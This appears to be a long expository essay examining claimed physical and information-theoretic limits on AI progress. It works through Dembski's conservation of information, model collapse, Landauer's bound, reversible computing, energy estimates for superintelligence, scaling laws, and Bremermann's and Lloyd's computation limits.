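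The law is about searches. Suppose treasure is buried on a large island, and digging at random finds it with probability *p*. A good map raises the probability to *q*. But a map could mark any spot on the island, so the treasure hunter first has to find the right map. According to Dembski, at most a fraction *p*/*q* of the possible searches succeed with probability *q*, so looking for a better search gains nothing overall.

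Let *p* be 1/1000 and *q* be 1/2. The island has a thousand places to dig, the hunter has time for one hole, and a shop sells a thousand maps. Assume that the average map does only as well as digging at random. The maps' probabilities of success then add up to 1,000 × 1/1000 = 1. At most two maps can succeed at least half the time, because each such map contributes at least 1/2 to that total. Two in a thousand is 1/500, which is *p*/*q*. In general, if a fraction *f* of the searches succeed with probability at least *q*, the average probability of success over all searches is at least *fq*. If that average is *p*, then *f* is at most *p*/*q*.

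A hunter who picks a map blindly has at most a 1/500 chance of getting one of the two good ones, and then a 1/2 chance of finding the treasure with it, so the overall chance is again at most 1/1000. In bits, getting a good map takes log₂ 500, or about nine, and finding the treasure with it takes one more, for the same total of about ten (log₂ 1000) as digging at random. An earlier paper by Dembski, *The Conservation of Information*, compares information to money because the accounts always have to balance.

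The argument depends on the assumption about the average map. The assumption holds if the maps together favour all the places on the island equally and the hunter is equally likely to pick any map. Dembski justifies this by the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to options that nothing distinguishes. But if one map in ten came from the pirates who buried the treasure, a tenth of the maps would succeed every time, which is fifty times the share that the bound allows. The arithmetic would still be valid, but the average search would be better than a blind one.

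Dembski's toy example contains a mistake that makes the law look stronger than it is. In Evolution News & Views' *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (2012), he imagines six machines, each of which delivers a different one of the numbers 1 to 6 half the time and each of the other five numbers a tenth of the time. Someone who wants a six has a 1/6 chance of picking the machine that favors six, and then a 1/2 chance of getting a six from it. He multiplies these to get 1/12 and concludes that searching for a machine is worse than rolling a die. A critic asked him to correct the sum, on a blog collected under the title *Five Years of "The Search for a Search"* (2015). The other five machines also produce sixes, which adds 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12, so on Dembski's assumptions a machine chosen blindly gives a six with probability 1/6, the same as a die.

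The same blog describes a deeper problem with *active information*, Dembski and Marks's measure of the help a search receives. They calculate log₂(*q*/*p*) for each possible target and take the average. In the blog's example, a player guesses a card drawn from a full pack. An oracle always tells the player the right answer, but the player refuses ever to name the two of diamonds. The player is right 51 times out of 52. But the two of diamonds contributes the logarithm of zero, which makes the average minus infinity, so the player scores below someone who guesses blindly.

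### Is the average search really blind?

Some of Dembski's critics accept the theorems. *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015) disputes only the conclusions drawn from them, and reports a simple model in which reproducing organisms find fitter forms far more effectively than random guessing.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had attacked the assumption of equal probabilities ten years earlier. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström 2005) was a reply to Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorems against evolution, which rests on the same kind of assumption. If every way of assigning fitness to DNA sequences were equally likely, the fitness of one sequence would be no guide to the fitness of similar ones. Changing a single letter in a healthy person's genome would be as harmful as writing a new genome at random, and at the rate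 at which human DNA mutates, everyone would be dead. In reality, similar genomes usually produce similar organisms, so a process that makes small changes and keeps the good ones can find improvements.

Dembski answers that an intelligent designer must have arranged such a convenient landscape. Häggström replies that there was never any reason to expect a uniform distribution from nature, since it is rarely a good model of physical or biological systems. Similar causes tend to have similar effects, and science can usually explain why without a designer. Dembski and Marks published a rebuttal, and The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007) announced a further reply titled "Uniform distribution is a model assumption". The Panda's Thumb's *Conservation of arguments* (2025) answers extracts from the new monograph in the same way, and adds that physical forces mostly act locally, so a mutation affecting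 earwax seldom disturbs the kidneys. An engineer or a learning program faces the same orderly world, where a small change to a working engine usually leaves one that nearly works.

*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* applies Dembski's law to AI, arguing that no number of training rounds can raise a system's functional information above what people originally put in unless a conscious agent intervenes. But the derivation of *p*/*q* concerns averages and doesn't involve consciousness. A human treasure hunter who picks blindly among the thousand maps does no better than a computer. If the law prevented machines from going beyond their inputs, it would prevent people from doing so too, and people would then be a counterexample to the law. Dembski also calls human-level AI a myth, but the reason he gives in the interview summarised in Mind Matters News' *Information, Evolution & AI* is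 that people learn to drive from far less data than Tesla's software needs. That argument compares efficiency and doesn't depend on any conservation law.

### Chess from the rules alone

Self-play is a clear test of the perpetual motion objection. In 2017 Google's DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that received the rules of chess but no human games or advice. Its neural network began with random settings, so at first it played almost at random. In games against itself, the program chose each move by looking ahead along lines the network suggested, which usually led to a better move than the network's first suggestion. It then adjusted the network to predict both the better move and the eventual winner. The slightly improved network made looking ahead more effective in the next games. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish,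 then one of the strongest chess programs and already far stronger than any human.

Dembski would probably say that somebody had smuggled the information in, which he calls *displacement*. *There is still no free lunch re* (2025) reprints his favourite example, a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986. The program starts with random letters, changes some of them, and keeps whichever version best matches a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Typing at random would produce the line about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, but the program produces it quickly. Dembski objects that the scoring rule already contains the sentence. He is right, so nobody could learn anything about *Hamlet* from running the program.

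The rules of chess don't list good moves, but they logically determine the best moves in any position, so in information theory's sense they already contain them. The data processing inequality allows a program's output to reveal everything its input determines, so it doesn't prevent AlphaZero from working out good moves from the rules alone, through a great deal of calculation. This could be called redistributing existing information. The biologist Peter Medawar used the phrase "conservation of information" in 1984 for the fact that a mathematical system yields only the consequences of its axioms. By that definition, Euclid's *Elements* contains no information beyond its opening pages, even though a student who had read only those pages could not do much geometry.

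Self-play could never have taught AlphaZero which opening a particular grandmaster prefers. The rules of chess don't determine that, so AlphaZero would have needed records of the grandmaster's games or some other evidence. A system needs data to learn facts about the outside world, but it can work out the consequences of what it already has by computation alone. Many discoveries draw on both. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet had to be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier relied on existing observations. They already contained information about Neptune, but nobody could use it until someone had done the calculation.

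Mutual information is a poor measure of this kind of gain because it treats the consequences as known from the start. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Finzi and colleagues, proposes a measure for learners with limited computing power. Data can be compressed into two parts, a model of the patterns and the details that the model fails to predict. *Epiplexity* is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract and put into the model. A million coin tosses have a great deal of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern to find. The researchers want to create or alter data sets to raise their epiplexity. By such a measure, a file of master-level chess games would probably offer a learner much more than the page of rules, even though a computer with unlimited time could generate the games from the page.

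### Training on one's own output

In chess the rules decide who has won, whatever the program believes. Language models often have no such referee. Zenil and colleagues consider a model trained only to imitate text that an earlier model has produced. If *Q* is the earlier model's distribution over texts and *R* is the successor's, the successor's average loss is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

The first term is the entropy of the earlier model's output, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far the successor differs from the earlier model, and is zero only if the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore a copy. The comparison with the overbalanced wheel fits here, because the process ends where it began.

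In practice the copy is usually worse, because the successor is trained on only a finite sample. Suppose a word makes up 1 per cent of a model's output, and the next model learns its word frequencies from a 100-word sample of that output. The word has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample, in which case no later generation can recover it. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two randomly drawn words differ, and show that in this simple process it falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* per generation, where *N* is the sample size. With samples of 100 words, about 37 per cent of the diversity is left after 100 generations, and eventually only one word remains. They do not claim that the formula describes the training of neural networks in general.

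Collapse also depends on discarding the original data. Studies that Zenil and colleagues review found that keeping this data alongside the synthetic text, or correcting the synthetic text, can prevent collapse. Even a dwindling supply of outside data may be enough. In their model, which has no sampling error, each generation mixes a share of real data with its predecessor's output. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 per cent of the initial error remains after 99 generations, although by then almost all the training data is synthetic. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error never goes away. With finite samples, the sample size must also grow quickly enough for the real data to outweigh the noise.

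*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* treats collapse as a sign that AI will always need human supervision. Zenil and colleagues draw the more defensible conclusion that a self-improving system needs some independent test of its work. A computer can check a proof or time a program, and an experiment can contradict a theory, without a person judging each result. They also identify a serious difficulty, which is that an AI meant to improve across every field may have to improve its own tests as well, whereas a chess program can rely on the same rules forever. If closely related models propose the changes, choose the targets and score the results, the scores may rise only because the models increasingly agree with one another.

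That difficulty could stall a badly designed project, but it is an engineering problem with known partial remedies. Zenil and colleagues argue that the remedy is *symbolic model synthesis*, meaning building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. They include any neural network that does this, and they write that the leading developers have already built it into their systems. Their claim that self-improvement is not near therefore applies mainly to models that only predict the next word, although they still regard the newer systems as limited.

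They also tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, against an ideal predictor that mixes the predictions of every program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can run this predictor exactly, but one property of such mixtures is easy to check. If a mixture gives a tenth of its weight to a simple method, it can never fall more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, behind that method. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind and the median was 36.5 bits behind, and the tests did not show that larger models came closer to the ideal. This is mildly encouraging for self-improvement, because a learner that makes poor use of its data can get better without any new data.

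### What a sealed machine could not do

Suppose that an AI runs in a sealed room with a power supply and a large library, but no instruments, visitors or network connection. By the data processing inequality, it cannot learn anything about the outside world beyond what the library and its own design already reveal. It could not find out how a coin landed in the street, or determine a physical constant that can't be worked out from the books. Redesigning itself repeatedly would not help, because every successor would be working from the same library.

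The same AI could still prove new theorems, write faster programs, find better ways to train its successors and notice what the library's authors had overlooked. It would eventually run out of such improvements, but neither the inequality nor Levin's law shows whether that would happen just above the human level or far beyond it.

Lawrence's unfinished theory explicitly assumes that no information passes between his "inaccessible game" and outside observers. AI developers have no reason to accept that condition. They give their systems new data and let them run experiments, and each surprising result adds information the system did not have. Some experiments take months however intelligent the experimenter is, so the need for data could slow self-improvement considerably in fields such as medicine. The effect could be much smaller in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check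 most results.

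## Landauer's bound on the energy cost of computing

Computation takes energy, so an AI sealed in a library could keep drawing conclusions only while its power supply lasted. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed a minimum for part of that energy. His principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which also rules out a ship that runs on the heat of the sea. This makes it the candidate most closely related to the case against perpetual motion. Several writers have since argued that energy requirements make superintelligence unattainable.

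### The heat from erasing a bit

Landauer's principle applies when a computer loses information. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Bennett and Landauer, *Scientific American*, 1985) gives the example of a rubber ball dropped from a height of either one metre or two. Without friction, the height of the bounce would always show where the ball started. With friction, the ball's energy turns into heat and it ends up at rest on the ground in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart.

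Resetting a computer's memory has the same effect. Imagine a particle in a box with a partition down the middle, where the left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to carry out a procedure that leaves the particle on the left wherever it began. The particle had two equally likely positions before and has one afterwards, so the memory's entropy falls by one bit. In physicists' units that is *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*, so

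*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At that minimum, erasing a full one-terabyte drive would take about as much energy as lifting a mosquito by a millimetre.

Ordinary logic also loses information. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. If all four combinations are equally likely, two bits go in and 0.81 bits come out, so the gate loses about 1.19 bits each time. The derivation doesn't depend on the design of the gate or the material of the memory, just as the calculation for the overbalanced wheel didn't depend on its hinges.

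### Testing the bound with a bead in water

For about fifty years nobody could test the principle, because the heat was too small to measure. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe a one-bit memory in which a microscopic bead in a liquid could sit in either of two energy valleys. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell towards Landauer's minimum and levelled off there.

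Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, erased the bit more completely and added a control. Every ten milliseconds a camera located a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres across, and a computer applied voltages that pushed the bead as if it were in a landscape of two valleys separated by a hill. To erase the bit, they lowered the hill, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the hill again and removed the tilt. The bead always finished in the right-hand valley. In the control they left out the tilt, so the bead finished in either valley at random and no information was lost.

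The experimenters calculated the energy each erasure took from the bead's path and the forces on it. Faster erasures took more energy. Their fitted formula gave an average of 2.1 *kT* for an erasure lasting about 15 seconds and 0.85 *kT* for one ten times slower. For an infinitely slow erasure it gave 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*, close to the predicted 0.693 *kT*. The control gave 0.05 *kT*, close to the expected zero. Some single erasures took less energy than the bound because random collisions with water molecules happened to help, but the average did not fall below it.

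The simple formula assumes that a memory's two states are the same size. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment in which the states were valleys of unequal size, and erasing a bit took less energy than *kT* ln 2 on average. The second law permits this because a bead that ends up in the larger valley loses less entropy.

Cooling the hardware lowers the bound in proportion to the temperature, but it doesn't lower the minimum total energy once refrigeration is included. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit at −269 °C, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. A refrigerator has to pump the heat out into the warm room, and by Carnot's result this takes at least 70 times as much energy as the heat it removes.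 The lowest possible total is therefore still *kT* ln 2, with *T* as the temperature of the room. Amir notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the memory's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton argued in 2005 that the principle has no independent basis. He said the usual analyses assume that the whole system obeys the second law, then calculate how much energy erasure must dissipate for that to be true. Physicists had used the result to explain why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules, cannot break the second law. Norton and John Earman had earlier posed a dilemma for such explanations. If the demon and its gas are an ordinary thermal system, the second law already applies to them and information adds nothing to the explanation. If they are not, the explanation needs a new physical principle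 with its own evidence. Norton adds in a later essay, *Hot Mess*, that Landauer's original paper made its results plausible without demonstrating them.

*Landauer Defended* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2013) defends a proof that a machine that violated Landauer's principle could be used to violate the second law. The proof answers the charge that nobody has proved the principle, but it relies on the second law. *Shakin' All Over* (2020) derives the principle from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, without separately assuming the second law. In a 2019 letter to the journal *Inference*, several physicists replied to Norton that the principle is easy to derive from basic physics and agrees with experiment.

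The charge of circularity does little damage, because the second law is supported by evidence from engines, chemistry and much else, not just by the heat that computers produce. A principle that follows from it therefore has all the independent support that an argument about AI could need. Norton also doubts that molecular-scale machines can come close to the ideal processes used in such proofs. If he is right, the real minimum is higher than *kT* ln 2, and computing without erasure would be harder than its supporters hope.

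### Computing without erasing

The bound applies only to lost information, and in 1973 Bennett showed that a computer doesn't have to lose any. Scientific American explains how with a gate that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin devised. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged. If it is 0, the other two also pass through unchanged, and if it is 1, they swap places. Anyone who knows the outputs can therefore work out the inputs.

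This gate computes AND when the first two inputs are the two bits and the third is 0. The third output is then 1 only if both bits are 1. Erasing the other two outputs would use the energy that the gate was meant to save. Bennett's solution is to copy the answer onto blank memory and then run the whole computation backwards. This returns every other bit to its starting value without erasing anything, so the computer can begin again.

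A reversible computer has to run slowly to save energy. Friction in a liquid is proportional to speed, so a mechanism that moves at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth of the energy over the same distance. Living cells come fairly close to working this way. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA moves by random jolts, sometimes backwards, and it wastes less energy when chemical conditions make it work more slowly. Correcting errors also uses energy, because a correction discards the information about what went wrong. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Hannah Earley showed in 2022 that a reversible computer must still give off some heat, although much less than a conventional one.

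Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company that tested a reversible chip called Ice River in 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes it as the first to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings energy back and forth like a pendulum. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. Presumably a conventional circuit would lose that many times as much energy, which would mean the adder saved about 29 per cent. On its website, Vaire predicts that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as a proof of concept. Reversible computing could in theory use less energy than Landauer's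 bound, but conventional chips use so much more than the bound that AI developers don't yet need to get past it.

### A brain's budget and a chip's

The human brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This is an upper limit on what a brain could do without reversible computing, and the actual figure may be far lower.

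Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Spread over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, this comes to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each operation erased ten bits, Landauer's minimum would be about 30 millionths of a watt. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but this one would have to be too low by a factor of about 700,000 for the brain to be at the limit.

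Davidson and colleagues also estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, an AI chip that draws 1,000 watts performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. This figure isn't directly comparable to the brain's 7 × 10²¹, which is the maximum number of bit erasures per second that the brain's energy use would allow. The chip's figure counts operations actually performed, and each one can erase many bits. Davidson and colleagues reason that an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, the limit at room temperature is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, three million times the efficiency of today's chips.

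Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but not the number of erasures a task requires. Nobody has proved that outperforming people takes any particular number of erasures, so anyone who argues that energy rules out superintelligence has to justify a number some other way.

### Stiefel and Coggan's power bill

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, conclude from a simulation of brain tissue that the brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as energy-efficient as computers running AI. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland used about 270 kilowatts to simulate ten million neurons in great biological detail, and needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts, compared with the 12 watts they estimate for a real brain.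 They also multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than the tissue.

They put this ratio, *f*, into what they call the Erasi equation, for the energy requirement of artificial superintelligence (ASI):

*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

*G* is the number of people the machine has to outdo together, and *s* is the margin. They set *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. To outdo one person, the machine would need 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outdo all eight billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the sun's output.

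Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, but Stiefel and Coggan use 9 × 10⁸, so their totals are four times too high. The totals are so large that correcting this error changes little. A worse problem is that they measured the energy needed to imitate brain tissue in detail, when the question is how much energy it takes to do what a brain does. A computer can add two numbers without simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which would take vastly more energy than the calculator itself uses.

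Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, and they think leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of a thousand, but they insist that the machine must do the same amount of computation. They don't count "shortcuts" such as 20,000 lines of very clever code, or accept success in limited domains, such as writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. Their conclusion depends on these stipulations, which would exclude even a program that did a scientist's job with a millionth of the computation. They compare the problem to pulling a cart, which takes the same energy whether an ox or a car does it. That is true of the minimum energy, but they estimated it from the energy use of one extremely inefficient system.

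Even if superintelligence did require a brain simulation in this much detail, Landauer's bound would not prevent it. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply that simulating one human brain at full speed would take about 4 × 10²³ operations a second. If each operation erases ten bits, the minimum power is about 13 kilowatts, roughly what four electric ovens use. With 64-bit numbers, each operation would erase more bits, and the minimum would be about 80 kilowatts. Nearly all of the power they estimate is therefore due to the inefficiency of present computers. They say that superintelligence is not impossible in principle and suggest that hardware more like living tissue might achieve it.

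### Hot chips and small exponents

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers makes a broader argument based on hardware. He argues that the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, usually neglects the physical reality of computation. In an earlier online forum post, under the username tim_dettmers, he said that the brain packs its computation far more densely than any classical computer ever will. He argued that a silicon structure that dense would overheat, and that even if engineers could cool it, they could not manufacture it. He pointed out that memory chips with only a few stacked layers already fail so often in production that they are barely profitable.

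These difficulties make it hard to fit an artificial brain into a skull, but a data centre can spread its chips over several buildings and cool each one. That costs money and slows communication, but no law of nature forbids it. A reader of the 2025 post objected that it ignored analog hardware, which might be far more efficient than today's chips. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, says the argument is much stronger against copying a whole brain than against AGI, because a better algorithm might need far less computation.

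Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, start from the *scaling laws* of language models. These formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, describe how a model's error falls as developers use more resources. The error is proportional to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the amount of data or computation, or the number of model parameters. If the exponent α is 0.1, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. For computing power, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.05, so the same reduction takes 10²⁰ times as much computing power. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, add that with an exponent of 0.1, even halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources, which they call unsustainable.

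The error in these formulas is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Some of it can't be removed, because nobody can always predict what a writer will put next. Critics have argued that the exponent is closer to 1/3 if this part is excluded, so halving the rest of the loss would take only eight times the resources. Succi and colleagues reply that the total still falls very slowly. Suppose the irremovable part is 0.2 and the removable part is 0.008, for a total of 0.208. Eight times the resources would halve the removable part to 0.004, but the total would fall by only 2 per cent, to 0.204. Their arithmetic is right, but the total is the wrong measure of progress, because no person or machine could get it below 0.2.

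Coveney and Succi concede that a slightly wrong prediction of the next word often does no harm, so the loss is a poor measure of how useful a model is. They also limit their argument to plain language models, excluding reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A scaling law describes one way of training, and a better method can change its constants or its exponent. It is only a regular pattern in past results, and it is much better evidence of the resources needed to continue with one method than of the resources needed for intelligence.

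### The room below the ceiling

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far AI could improve before it reached physical limits. They published the estimates with the research organisation Forethought and call their work a rough research note. The table gives their estimate of the room left for each kind of improvement, as a multiple of the level in early 2025.

| Kind of improvement | Estimated room | Basis |
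|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ times | Comparison with human learning |
| Chips of the present type | 200 times | An outside engineering estimate |
| Chips at Landauer's bound | 3 million times | Ten erasures per operation |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 300,000 times | More solar power and a larger share of it for AI |
| Chip production with all the sun's energy | A further billion times | The sun's total output |

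Only the figure for chips at Landauer's bound comes from Landauer's principle. The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues expected a future model to need 10²⁹ FLOP of training, 10⁵ times as much as a human lifetime of learning. They then added four to twelve orders of magnitude for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, and took the middle of the range. Even if software could not improve at all, better chips and more of them, running on energy captured on Earth, would still allow about 10¹² times as much computation as in early 2025.

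Recent price trends are also evidence against a fixed energy requirement for intelligence. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The rate of decline varies a great deal between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

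Prices also put a rough limit on energy use. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, four hundredths of a cent buys about 14,000 joules, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 12 minutes. Unless OpenAI sells its answers well below cost, the model uses no more than that per question. Stiefel and Coggan's simulation would need 7.7 × 10¹³ joules for one second of human thought. The comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model, and a multiple-choice exam tests only a small part of what people can do. But it shows that the energy needed to simulate a brain can greatly overstate the energy a task requires.

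A 13-fold annual fall cannot last forever, and if it came from better chips alone, they would reach Landauer's bound in about six years. Roodman and Bye find that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing power is, so most of the fall so far has come from sources other than better chips. Better programs and training methods can reduce the number of operations a task needs, and Landauer's principle doesn't limit that reduction.

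## Bremermann's limit and other ceilings on speed and memory

Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy a computer loses as heat when it erases information. Other laws of physics limit how fast a computer can run and how much it can store, even if it never erases anything. Hans-Joachim Bremermann made an early attempt to calculate such a limit in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He conjectured that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass.

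### From mass to bits per second

Bremermann counted every bit that travels along a channel inside the system, for example between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit. He assumed that the computer represents bits by energy levels, so the receiving part has to tell one level from another. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within Δ*E* takes at least *h*/Δ*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A fast measurement can therefore distinguish only widely spaced levels.

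The best use of a fixed amount of energy *E* is to divide it into as many parcels as possible, each just large enough to detect in the time available. With one bit per parcel, the computer handles at most *E*/*h* bits per second. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², one gram of matter contains 9 × 10¹³ joules, so the limit per gram is

(9 × 10¹³) / (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second

which Bremermann rounded up to 2 × 10⁴⁷. Some colleagues complained that this was too imprecise and wanted sharper estimates for particular machines. He replied that its importance lay in its universality, since it applied to serial and parallel computers alike, whatever their construction.

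### Why exhaustive search fails

Bremermann then imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, running for ten billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Multiplying these figures by his limit gives about 4 × 10⁹² bits, so he concluded that such a computer could process no more than about 10⁹³.

Many simple problems have more possibilities than that. He cited an estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves in chess. A mosaic of 100 by 100 black or white tiles has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰⁰⁰. Even a puzzle with 310 yes-or-no choices has more than 10⁹³ combinations, and each further choice doubles the number.

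Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not be enough for machines to play chess, recognise patterns or prove theorems, but not that they would never do so. He said programmers also needed *heuristics*, meaning any method that helps to rule out unpromising possibilities without examining them. "We must look for quality, for refinements, for tricks", he wrote.

He applied the same reasoning to evolution. Ten thousand genes with two versions each have about 10³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so life on Earth could have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Evolution still produced human beings, which is strong evidence that intelligence can arise without an exhaustive search.

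Heuristics can also fail, as Bremermann found when he tried to imitate evolution on a computer. His programs made small changes to a trial solution and kept the improvements, but they often got stuck. Suppose two switches score 1/2 when both are off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. A program that starts with both off and changes one switch at a time will never find the best setting, because turning on either one lowers the score. Bremermann tried combining solutions from different starting points, in imitation of sexual reproduction. This worked well on one type of problem with four variables or fewer, but with eight the process stalled again.

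### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Bremermann's derivation misused the uncertainty principle. The principle limits how fast a system can change, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). It does not set a minimum time for measuring energy accurately, which Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed in the 1960s. A quantum system whose energy has a spread of Δ*E* needs at least *h*/(4Δ*E*) to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its initial state.

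In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a similar result for the average energy *E*, measured from the lowest energy the system can have:

*t* ≥ *h*/4*E*

Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, gives a short proof. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each with a share *pₙ* and an energy *Eₙ*, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap *S* between the starting state and the state at time *t* begins at 1 and reaches 0 when the two are perfectly distinguishable. It is a complex number with real part Σ *pₙ* cos(2π*Eₙt*/*h*) and imaginary part −Σ *pₙ* sin(2π*Eₙt*/*h*). For any *x* that is not negative,

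cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*)

Substituting 2π*Eₙt*/*h* for *x* and averaging over the levels gives

Re *S* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im *S*

When the overlap is zero, both its parts are zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h*, so *t* is at least *h*/4*E*.

If every logical operation takes the computer to a new distinguishable state, it can perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second. This is four times Bremermann's formula, so his conjecture was roughly right despite the faulty derivation. Dividing the work among more components doesn't raise the limit, because if a thousand logic gates share the energy of one, each runs a thousandth as fast.

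*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that quantum computers already reach this limit if *E* includes only the energy of the interactions that carry out the operations. Conventional electronics runs far below it, because each operation moves millions of electrons.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd used the theorem to describe a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If it could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

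Its memory has a limit too, because storing *n* bits requires a system with at least 2ⁿ distinguishable states. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on the entropy of a system with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R*. In bits, the *Bekenstein bound* is

4π²*RE* / (*hc* ln 2)

where *c* is the speed of light. Storing more bits therefore takes either more space or more energy, and too much energy in too small a space collapses into a black hole, which reaches the bound exactly. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for his laptop is much lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he calculated the entropy of the hot radiation that would fill the litre.

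No signal can cross the laptop faster than light, which takes about a third of a nanosecond. Each bit could flip more than eight billion times in that period, so most of the computation would have to run in parallel, with distant parts working independently. Compressing the machine would shorten the delay, but only until it collapsed into a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, far smaller than a proton, and Lloyd calculates that it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

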